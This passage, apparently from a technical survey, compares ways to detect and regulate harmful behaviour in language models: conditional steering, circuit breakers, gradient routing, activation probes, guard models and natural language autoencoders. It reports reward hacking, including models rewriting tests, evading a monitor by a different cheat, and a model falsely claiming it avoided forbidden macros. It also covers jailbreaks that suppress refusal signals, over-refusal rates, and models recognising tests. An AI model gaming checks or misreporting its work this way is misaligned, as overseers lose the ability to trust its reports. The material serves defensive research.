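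To find the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 pairs of opening words, one refusing and one complying. For the condition vector, they used 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. For each vector, they subtracted the average activation and took the direction along which the activations then varied most. They then searched over the training examples to choose the layer, the threshold and whether the check should trigger above or below it. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the check took place at layer 7 and triggered when the score was below 0.048, a much lower threshold than the example's 0.8.

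They tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. With it, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of the harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of the harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Qwen 1.5 Chat refused 90.7% of the harmful prompts, up from 45.8%, and 2.2% of the harmless ones, up from 0%. The other models showed the same pattern, whereas steering without a condition increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

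Developers can combine conditions into rules, such as refusing a prompt if it contains hate speech *or* asks for a legal opinion. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which could suit a health assistant. This also worked for subjects missing from the training examples, but worked less well when the permitted subject was close in meaning to the forbidden ones. All these conditions concern the subject of a request. They would have missed the PocketOS deletion because it followed from a request about a harmless subject.

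This regulator resembles an activation probe in its weights, evidence and authority, so anything that lowers the harm signal in the activations may also keep the regulator from acting.

Later methods make the intervention more selective. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of steering using both the harm and refusal directions; SafeSwitch, which uses a trained probe as the trigger; and AlphaSteer, which learns a change meant to have almost no effect on harmless prompts, though this is hard to achieve. *Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaSteer lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, from 92% to 66% on a set of mathematics problems and from 73% to 23% on a set of competition problems. A small unwanted change may matter more in such models because it affects every token of a long chain of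 reasoning, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Training the regulator into the weights

Representation rerouting, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 under the name "circuit breakers", needs no extra software after training. Training changes the weights so that activations for harmful content are at right angles to the original ones, while activations for harmless content stay close to the originals. In two dimensions, it might turn (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which is at right angles to it because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Later layers would have used (3, 1) to continue the harmful text, but they can't use (−1, 3) that way. Rerouting depends on whatever difference between harmful and harmless content the weights have learned to respond to, rather than on an explicit threshold.

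Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compare rerouting with conditional steering and with their own method. They first examine how jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, affect the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks that gave the model a persona left the harm signal high and suppressed the refusal signal. Attacks that rephrased the request suppressed the harm signal, and attacks that disguised it as computer code suppressed both. With persona and rephrasing attacks, both signals became strong once the model was writing its harmful answer, but by then it rarely changed course.

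HARC trains the model to have both signals active on harmful requests, at the prompt and during the first 32 tokens of the reply. At the prompt, the penalty for a harmful request is

max(0, *m* − *p*harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*ref)

where *p*harm and *p*ref are the cosine similarities of the activations to the two directions and *m* is the minimum that the designers want. If *m* were 0.5 and an attack left the harm signal at 0.6 and the refusal signal at 0.1, the penalty would be 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal. Training would then strengthen the refusal signal on such prompts. A further penalty keeps the model's replies to harmless prompts close to what they were.

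The table shows Chua and colleagues' reported results, in percent. "Attacks" is the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak, "over-refusal" is the share of harmless prompts refused in one test, and "ability" is the average of five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, following instructions and conversation. Ordinary refusal training used the same examples as HARC.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks | Over-refusal | Ability | Qwen-2.5-7B: attacks | Over-refusal | Ability |
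|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 43.0 | 10.9 | 66.8 | 63.2 | 9.1 | 71.4 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7 | 23.9 | 64.7 | 25.7 | 33.9 | 63.0 |
| Conditional steering | 35.5 | 28.3 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 12.6 | 69.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 12.0 | 11.3 | 66.6 | 50.9 | 5.7 | 70.1 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 67.0 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 71.7 |

Conditional steering looks much weaker here than in Lee and colleagues' tests. Jailbreaks probably account for part of the difference, because an attack that changes the activations can prevent the condition from being met. But over-refusal also more than doubled on Llama, in a test that contains no attacks, so the vectors or thresholds may have been a poor fit for this model. Rerouting worked well on Llama, with almost no drawbacks, but much less well on Qwen, so a developer cannot assume that a regulator that works in one network will work in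 another.

HARC has the best overall balance in the table, but its inventors ran the comparison, and each row comes from a single training run. They also did not test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC. Its weakest result is on requests disguised as code, where the attack success rate on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. The improved regulator still depended on the network's own detection. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens existing signals, and these requests produced almost none at the prompt.

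Anyone who can change a model's weights can weaken a regulator stored in them, so these methods are meant for models whose developers keep control of the weights.

### When a model mentions the risk and complies

If detecting and refusing are distinct, a model can detect a harmful request without refusing it. Zheng and colleagues call this the awareness–compliance gap and measure it in reasoning models. They count a model as aware if its written reasoning contains a word such as "illegal", "harmful" or "misleading", and as compliant with safety if it does not carry out the harmful request.

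In one example, a user asks for a blog post that endorses an essential oil as a treatment for all mental disorders, including schizophrenia. The model's reasoning includes a rule against spreading harmful or misleading information and the option of adding a caveat, but the model still writes the endorsement.

The model in that example had received a reminder to be responsible both before and after the user's request. With this reminder, Qwen3-14B's awareness was nearly perfect across four sets of harmful requests, but the model still fulfilled between 6% and 18% of them, so the gap was about that large.

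The measure probably overstates awareness. The reminder includes an instruction not to produce "harmful or misleading content", and both adjectives are on the list of words that count as awareness. A model that only repeated its instructions would count as having recognised a risk. The sentence marked as awareness in the essential oil example is close to such a repetition. Two people checked samples and agreed well on whether the words signalled safety-related behaviour, but repeating a safety instruction might also pass that check.

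Zheng and colleagues' method, Self-Guard, tries to close the gap by steering. They calculate the average shift that the reminder causes in the model's activations over 1,000 harmful requests, then add more of that shift while the model runs. The steering applies to every prompt, so it is not conditional regulation. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-14B fulfilled.

| Set of requests | No reminder | Reminder | Reminder and steering |
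|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 38.0% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| SORRY-Bench | 45.9% | 18.2% | 13.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 33.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| FORTRESS | 47.2% | 14.4% | 11.2% |

The reminder, which is only text, accounts for most of the improvement. The steering adds a smaller improvement, with little loss in performance. The model's score on one mathematics test stayed at 93%, and its score on a set of 30 competition problems fell from 80% to 73%, about two problems.

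Zheng's and Karne's findings suggest different repairs. If a model detects a risk but complies anyway, the monitor works and the regulator is at fault, so a stronger link between them should help. If softer wording lowers the harm signal itself, a stronger link would not solve the problem, and the monitor needs better training or another source of evidence. Chua's comparison of jailbreaks suggests that both failures happen, depending on the attack. Zheng and colleagues also use a different measure from Karne. They look for words in the model's reasoning, while Karne reads its activations.

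### Confining a function to chosen weights

All the regulators described so far leave the unwanted ability in the network and are meant to prevent its use. Gradient routing instead controls where in the network an ability develops, so that developers can remove it. During training, each example produces a gradient, which specifies how much to change each weight. Gradient routing multiplies these changes by a mask that depends on the example. If an example would change two weights by +0.2 and −0.1, the mask (0, 1) leaves the first weight unchanged and still changes the second by −0.1.

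*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on a language model with 0.7 billion weights. The researchers chose 20 words and word parts related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and confined what the model learned from them to one region of the network. When they deleted that region, the model became worse at predicting text about dangerous biology, even with those 20 words and word parts left out of the score. Much of the related knowledge had apparently collected in the same region without anyone labelling it, an effect the researchers call absorption.

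The deletion also damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text, at first slightly more than its predictions of biology text. A short round of further training on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. After the researchers then retrained the model on two biology documents, its prediction error was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The remaining difference is clear but modest, and Cloud and colleagues say that results depend heavily on the designer's choice of data, region and mask.

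In a second experiment, on training pressure, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond, which it was supposed to reach, and a ghost, which it was supposed to avoid. The trainers could see which one it had reached in only some rounds, and the agent could tell which squares they could check. Ordinary training with rewards taught the agent to avoid the ghost under oversight and to seek out a nearby ghost otherwise. Gradient routing used the same labels to direct learning about the diamond and the ghost into different modules. With the ghost module switched off, an agent trained this way with 5% oversight did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much.

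In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a given value. It returned a solution and a program to test it, and earned the reward if the solution passed. So it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by substituting an easier problem. A monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

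When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing the test and instead removed the rule in about 26% of its attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

Their method, GRAFT, does not change the reward. It adds two sets of new neurons to the network, called "retain" and "forget". If the monitor flags an attempt, GRAFT updates only the forget neurons, at double strength. Otherwise it updates both sets. In the example with two weights, if the second belongs to the forget set, a flagged attempt would have the mask (0, 2) and change the weights by 0 and −0.2. The researchers also trained the retain neurons alone on separate programming problems that offered no way to cheat. After training, they deleted the forget neurons.

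Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterwards, cheating of all kinds fell nearly to zero. On a version of the task that made cheating impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Adding and deleting the same neurons without routing left cheating at about 22%, so the routing contributed to the drop.

In this experiment, a monitor with a large blind spot was useful because its verdicts did not affect the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it. However, the kinds of cheating it missed never became common during training, presumably because replacing the test was easy and earned the full reward. The result therefore does not show that deleting the forget neurons would remove an undetected kind of cheating that the model had already learned. In experiments with a much smaller model, catching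 some forms of cheating was enough to suppress others, which is some evidence that deletion can do this. But to keep performance up in those experiments, the researchers also penalised flagged cheating when the forget neurons were switched off, which brought back some of the pressure to evade the monitor.

Gradient routing gives parts of one network separate weights and partly separate training. But activations still pass freely between the parts while the network runs, so routing alone does not functionally isolate them. The unwanted part keeps affecting the rest until something outside the network removes it or switches it off. An inlined reference monitor similarly depends on outside software for its isolation.

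Two designs from 2026 make the switch a permanent feature. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* trains a core network together with small modules for particular subjects. The serving software can then give each user the core and only the modules they may access. During training, an example from a module's subject always updates that module, and also updates the core with a probability that the designer sets. A higher probability makes the model more competent in the subject but leaves more of that competence in the core, where switching off the module cannot remove it.

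*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or "experts". Hazardous text changes only a designated group of experts and the routers that choose among experts. General text changes the routers and the original experts while the designated group is switched off, so the original experts learn to work without it and their own hazardous knowledge fades. This separates the two groups more strictly, but it may lose the benefit of absorption. Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption in an earlier design whose modules never ran together. If some hazardous text is unlabelled, the model trains on it with the designated experts switched off, and the original experts may learn it instead.

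## Experiments comparing guard models with readers of a model's internals

Developers can also monitor a network without changing its processing. A guard model reads the network's input and output text, while an activation probe reads its internal activations. The two designs differ in their weights as well as in what they read, and several studies have compared how many harmful cases each finds.

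### How an activation probe works

To train a linear probe, a developer collects prompts labelled harmful or harmless, runs each one through the model and saves the activations from one layer. Because a prompt has many tokens, the developer either averages their activations or keeps only those of the last token. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, write the probe's score as

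*s* = *w*₀ + **w** · **z**

where **z** contains the averaged activations, **w** has one weight for each activation and *w*₀ is a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) converts the score into an estimated probability of harm. Fitting software adjusts **w** and *w*₀ until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose there are only two activations, and the software has found the weights 0.8 and −0.5 and the constant −1. A prompt with activations (3, 1) scores 0.9, which means a 71% probability of harm. A prompt with activations (1, 2) scores −1.2, or 23%.

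The developer then chooses a threshold for flagging a prompt. One method is to run the probe on 10,000 harmless prompts and set the threshold at the score that only 100 of them exceed, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. This works for any monitor that produces a score, so researchers can compare very different monitors at the same false-positive rate.

A linear probe weighs each activation separately, so it can miss a pattern that matters only when two activations are high together. Oldfield and colleagues add terms for products of activations. In the example, a weight of 0.4 on the product 3 × 1 would raise the first prompt's score to 2.1 and its probability to 89%. The probe can skip these terms when the linear score is already decisive, for instance when the probability is below 20% or above 80%. In their tests, this staged version often performed as well as the full probe and used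 only slightly more weights per prompt than a linear probe.

### How a guard model works and what it costs

A guard model is usually a language model fine-tuned to classify text. It takes a prompt or response, inserted into a template, and generates a verdict such as "unsafe". Developers can also compute a score by comparing the probabilities the guard gives to "safe" and "unsafe", then set a threshold on that score as they would for a probe.

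Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta, has eight billion weights. A linear probe for Google's Gemma-3-27B has 5,377 weights and reads activations that the model computes anyway. Khatri and colleagues report that their probe, a small neural network with 12.6 million weights, took less than a millisecond, while the model took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate a response. They cite delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for various guard models. A guard that screens prompts delays the start of the response, one that screens responses delays its delivery, and running either on another server adds network time.

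A guard model can supervise any model whose text it can read, including one available only through a company's interface. A probe needs access to the supervised model's activations, and an ordinary probe works only on the model it was trained on.

### Small probes against large guards

Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive a model. They then compared the probes with five separate models on about 1,700 test prompts. The table shows F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful:

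F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Monitor | Weights | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on Gemma-3-27B | 5,377 | 86.9 |
| Probe with product terms | 1.4 million | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not public | 86.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not public | 83.2 |
| o3-mini | Not public | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.0 billion | 76.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.6 billion | 69.9 |

The probes had an advantage because they were trained on the same collection the test prompts came from. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the general-purpose models for this data and did little to optimise their instructions. Those models were also far weaker than current ones.

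On a different collection, ToxicChat, the linear probe's F1 fell to 46.3. It still found 79% of the toxic prompts, but it flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones. Only about 7% of the prompts were toxic, so roughly two out of three flags were false. Oldfield and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the two collections' different standards for what counts as harmful.

Khatri, who works at a company called Wrynx, and colleagues obtained similar results with probes on Llama-3.1-8B. On the AEGIS 2.0 collection, their probe had an F1 score of 83.5, against 81.9 for the guard model WildGuard and 77.3 for Llama Guard 3. On BeaverTails it scored 82.7, below WildGuard's 84.4 and the 89.9 of another guard model, BeaverDam. They trained a probe for each collection but took the guards' scores from earlier publications. Their highest score, 99.1, is from a set that excluded adversarial prompts. They also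 argue that activations give the defender a signal that an outside attacker cannot reach. However, a model trained or prompted against an internal reader can defeat that reader.

### When the harm lies in how an agent uses a tool

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, September 2026) tested monitors on records of agents using tools. It distinguishes harmful content, which a message states directly, from unsafe tool use, which depends on whether an action fits its context. For example, an agent may pay the correct amount to the correct vendor when the user had only authorised it to review the invoice. The PocketOS deletion was also unsafe tool use, since no message in it needed to look harmful.

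To isolate unsafe tool use, Jiao and Anderson used pairs of records with the same messages and final action. The records differed only in that one left out information from the description of the tool the agent called. A monitor should score the unsafe record higher, and guessing would do so half the time. The verdict scores of three guard models did no better than chance, but a direction in the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly. When the researchers made the same change to a tool the agent never called, the activation signal fell close to chance, so it was not simply a response to missing text.

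The guards had apparently computed a distinction that their verdicts did not reflect. Jiao and Anderson therefore built TACIT, which feeds the record of an agent's work into an open language model and trains a probe on that model's activations. The table shows macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe records, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Monitor based on Qwen3-4B | Trained on part of every benchmark | Tested on a benchmark left out of training |
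|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, the best released guard, used as published | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, combining several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

Most of TACIT's lead disappears on unfamiliar benchmarks. When Jiao and Anderson trained all the weights of Qwen3-4B on the same examples, it scored 84.2, better than the linear probe and only 2 points below the best version of TACIT. The gap between 62.3 and 86.2 therefore comes mostly from training on examples from the same benchmarks and little from reading activations, which may be why the lead shrinks on other benchmarks. Reading activations was much faster, however. The probe took 0.36 hours to train, compared with 2.11 for the fully trained model, and TACIT gave a verdict in 40 milliseconds, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard, a guard of the same size that writes a longer answer.

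TACIT has its own weights and reads the agent's record as text, not the agent's activations, so it is closer to a guard model than to an internal mechanism. The experiment supports reading a separate monitor's activations instead of its written verdict, but provides little evidence about whether the monitor should be inside the agent. The tests scored complete records, so they do not establish how long before a harmful action TACIT would raise an alarm.

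### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) concerns the monitored model's own activations. Goodfire is an interpretability company and sells a product called Silico, so it has a commercial interest in the method. Its researchers ran three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. These rates depend on a fairly broad definition of cheating, since the examples range from copying a memorised solution, against instructions, to reasoning about hidden tests.

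The researchers found a direction in the activations by comparing simple, artificial examples of code. To check its meaning, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use. Because the direction came from code, this match suggests that it represents something like gaming a metric and not just a feature of the code examples. According to Goodfire, probes based on such signals caught cheating that a language model missed when reading the agent's written reasoning, and also worked on data unlike their training examples.

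*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* provides separate support. Its method breaks activations down into recurring patterns, then uses a linear classifier to estimate reward hacking at each token. The method distinguished hacking from benign behaviour in several model families, including fine-tuned versions it had not been trained on.

A probe can outperform a language model for reasons other than its access to activations. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* presents nine tasks in which GPT 5.2 reads a model's written reasoning and does poorly on cases that differ from the examples provided. Probes often did better, but so did a classifier that used only word frequencies. Since that classifier had no access to activations, at least some of the probes' advantage probably comes from training on labelled examples of the task.

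### Requests that the model would answer

A monitor adds no protection by flagging a harmful request that the model would refuse anyway. Karne therefore measured recall separately on requests that Gemma-4-31B-IT refused and those it answered, using the 647 requests described earlier, whose wording varied while their intent stayed fixed. With the most indirect wording, the model answered 340 and refused 307.

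Karne tested seven monitors, four of which are guard models that read only the prompt. The other three read Gemma's activations: a linear probe, an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight most, and Latent Guard, which measures whether a prompt's activations are more similar to those of known harmful prompts or known harmless ones. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows results for the most indirect wording. The last column covers the 344 requests that Gemma refused in the bluntest wording but answered in a softer one.

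| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.55 | 0.26 | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.63 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.67 | 0.21 | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.71 | 0.22 | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.66 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 261 |

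Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones. The difference was small for gpt-oss-safeguard, the largest guard, but with the intermediate wording it caught refused requests 2.0 times as often. Even when the false-positive rate was raised to 10%, the guard models caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average, and missed more than a third of the 344.

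The internal readers were the best at catching requests that the model refused, but three of the four guards were better at catching requests that it answered. As described earlier, softer wording lowers the harm signal in the model's activations, so the internal readers have less evidence to work with in the same cases where the model fails to refuse.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Karne's results also show that a probe can look better than a guard on average and still add less protection. With the most indirect wording, the attention probe flagged 45% of all 647 requests, and Qwen3Guard flagged 40%. Of the requests that the model answered, the probe flagged 22% and Qwen3Guard flagged 26%. The probe's overall lead came entirely from requests that the model would have refused anyway.

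Oldfield et al. and Khatri et al. measured performance on all prompts, regardless of how the model would respond to them, so their results are compatible with Karne's. Their results support using probes as low-compute classifiers of harmful text, but do not establish how many of the supervised model's own failures a probe would catch.

The agent studies, by contrast, do measure detection of a model's failures. In two of Jiao and Anderson's benchmarks, a record counts as unsafe only if the agent took the unsafe action, and Goodfire's probes look for cheating that the model is carrying out. Another possible difference is that an agent gaming a test may represent the gaming in its activations, while a model that answers an indirect request may never represent the request as very harmful.

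### Separate weights and shared errors

Combining monitors should help considerably if their errors are independent. Karne found, however, that 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than independence would predict, even though the guard models have different weights from Gemma and four different organisations developed them. Only nine of the 21 pairs consist of two guards or two internal readers, so at least six of those 15 combine a guard with an internal reader. Using different evidence therefore did not reliably prevent shared errors either.

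Of the 344 requests, the best pair reduced the number missed from 153 to 108, but flagging a request whenever either monitor did raised the false-positive rate to 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so the second monitor caught only eight more. When Karne held all seven monitors together to a 1% false-positive rate, they missed 184, more than the best single monitor did. Each added monitor produces its own false alarms, so all the thresholds must be stricter to keep the combined rate at 1%.

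A likely cause is that the monitors and the model all treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this in Qwen3Guard by calculating the average difference in its activations between the most indirect and the bluntest versions of a request. Adding that difference to the activations for indirect requests, without altering the text, raised the share that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100%. Adding a similar difference calculated from harmless requests raised it to 96%, whereas a random change of the same size had no effect. The guard was therefore responding largely to bluntness itself. Karne did this experiment on only one guard, and other shared cues may also contribute.

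### What different training changed

Karne then trained Qwen3Guard further on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The table shows the results in percent, again with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts. "Alarming words" refers to harmless requests that contain words associated with harm.

| Added training examples | Recall on answered requests | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, alarming words | Recall on 24 other benchmarks |
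|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46 |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64 |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55 |

When indirect wording was added only to the harmful training examples, the guard learned to associate it with harm and flagged 16% of harmless requests that were worded indirectly. Including the same range of wordings in the harmless examples removed most of these false positives, while recall on answered requests stayed at 89%.

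When Karne tried to reduce the remaining false alarms by adding 1,350 safe requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, the guard's recall on the 24 other benchmarks fell back to 44%. Most of these requests were indirect, and the guard apparently learned that indirect requests are safe. Adding harmless requests containing alarming words in all three wordings, and penalising changes in the guard's scores for harmless text, worked better. This halved the false alarms on alarming words to 4.8% and kept recall on answered requests at 88%.

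The guard's weights were separate from Gemma's before and after this training, and it received the same kind of evidence. Only its training changed, which made it less likely to make the same mistakes as Gemma. The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar benchmarks, where recall rose by 11 percentage points instead of 65. Karne also did not retrain any of the internal readers, so the experiment does not show whether the same examples would improve a probe.

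### Describing activations in words

A probe gives a score for something that its developers already know to look for. A natural language autoencoder instead produces a written description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic with two copies of the monitored model. One copy receives the activations for a single token and writes a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. If **h** is the original and **ĥ** the reconstruction, training reduces

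‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

the squared distance between them. For example, reconstructing (3, 1) as (2, 1) gives an error of 1. Anthropic first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, because without this step the describing copy produced nonsense. The main training then rewarded descriptions that made accurate reconstruction possible. It raised the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction recovered from between 0.3 and 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.8.

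The design mixes internal and external supervision. The copies start with the monitored model's weights but then train separately. They get their evidence from inside the model and have no authority over what it does.

Anthropic used the method to audit its models before release. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a type of coding shortcut, but it used one anyway and added a line to its program claiming it had not. The descriptions of its activations included references to misleading a grader, which did not appear in its written output.

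The researchers also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests. They examined descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also counted 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. Nobody can check directly whether the model regarded something as a test. But the descriptions mentioned tests no more often, and sometimes less often, when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected the model's judgement.

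The descriptions also contain false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that the rate of false statements stayed roughly level during training. They therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they check by other means.

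*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) explains why accurate reconstruction cannot guarantee accurate descriptions. Suppose the describing copy always swapped "harmful" and "harmless", and the reconstructing copy learned to undo the swap. The reconstruction would be just as accurate, but the descriptions would mislead anyone who read them.

Denamganaï then tested how well a monitor, itself a language model, could use the descriptions to distinguish a true account of a conversation from similar accounts with one or two altered claims. On a scale from 0% for uninformative evidence to 100% for a perfect ranking, the monitor scored 12% with the descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with those for Gemma-3-12B. When given the conversation itself, it scored at least 92%. In another test, the monitor had to judge whether a hint in the prompt had caused the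 model's answer, which the conversation alone could not settle. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports more favourable results. Qwen3-8B usually identified three document attributes, which chat assistants are probably not trained to report, more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the document itself. The descriptions can therefore reveal information that the model does not report when asked, though they are unreliable on details. A probe seems better suited to a specific question with labelled examples, while an autoencoder is more useful when auditors do not yet know what to look for.

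The computation required also limits autoencoders to selective use. Describing the activations for one token takes about 500 tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Developers may be able to keep using an autoencoder after they adjust a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models without retraining the autoencoders, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

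### Probes that transfer between models

An ordinary probe stops working when a developer switches to a model with a different number of activations. Even if the number is the same, the new model may store the same information differently. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) of Qualcomm get around this by using a fixed set of example prompts called anchors. They combine each prompt's activations from all layers, then measure the angle between the combined activations for a new prompt and those for each anchor.

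Suppose there are two anchors, one harmful and one harmless. In one model, the activations for a new prompt might be at 40° to the harmful anchor and 75° to the harmless one. In another, the angles might be 45° and 70°. Each model produces two angles with the same meaning, however many activations it has, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run on the other's. The developer must run the new model on the anchors once but needs no labelled examples from it.

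Bakker and Louizos measured how often a probe ranks a random unsafe case above a random safe one, where 50% is chance. On BeaverTails, probes scored 94.9% on the model they were trained on and 86.4% on a new model, so they kept 81% of their margin above chance (36.4 of 44.9 percentage points). On Toxic-chat, they scored 87.5% and 83.6%, keeping 90% of the margin.

These probes were trained on labels from Llama Guard 3, not on human judgements. If the guard systematically misses something, the probes may learn to miss it too, and transferring them would spread the error to other models. Llama Guard 3 was the weakest monitor in Karne's test, although it classified only prompts there, whereas here it also received the responses.

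Successful transfer also suggests that models trained by different companies organise information about harm in similar ways, which may help explain why a guard with its own weights can still miss the same requests as the model it supervises. However, transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained directly on the new model worked well, so a developer would still need some labelled examples from that model to check whether a transferred probe is reliable.

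## Experiments on models that judge themselves or similar models

If models from different companies make similar mistakes, a guard model from another company offers less protection than might be expected from its separate weights, and a judge with the same weights as the agent might offer even less.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a measure of shared errors has to discount that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency:

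*k* = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

Here *c*obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and *c*exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent.

Suppose an agent and its judge would each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 810 questions and both wrong on 10, so *c*exp is 0.82. If they instead get 70 of the same questions wrong, both are right on 870, *c*obs is 0.94, and *k* is 0.12 / 0.18, or 0.67. A *k* of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. Agreement rises only from 82% to 94%, but the number of questions on which the judge cannot be relied on to correct the agent rises from 10 to 70.

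Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, makes two changes. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, because a judge that would have picked wrong option B may still reject wrong option C. It also uses the probabilities that the models give to all the options. If one model gives two options 70% and 30% and the other gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement on that question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. For questions with *n* options, the agreement expected by chance is

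*c*exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*n* − 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The rest of the calculation is the same as before.

In the example, suppose each question has four options, both models are always certain, and they choose the same wrong option on 42 of the 70 questions. They then agree on 912 questions, compared with about 813 expected by chance, and CAPA is 0.53. For a verdict with two options, such as allowing or refusing a command, CAPA equals error consistency if the models are certain.

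The chance formula assumes that independent models, when they answer incorrectly, are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. In real exams, one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, so part of the measured similarity may come from the questions. This makes little practical difference for supervision, because a judge that shares an error will miss it whatever the cause.

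### Shared errors between companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) meas ​ures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. This measure corresponds to the 42 out of 70 in the worked example. It doesn't show how often both models get a question wrong.

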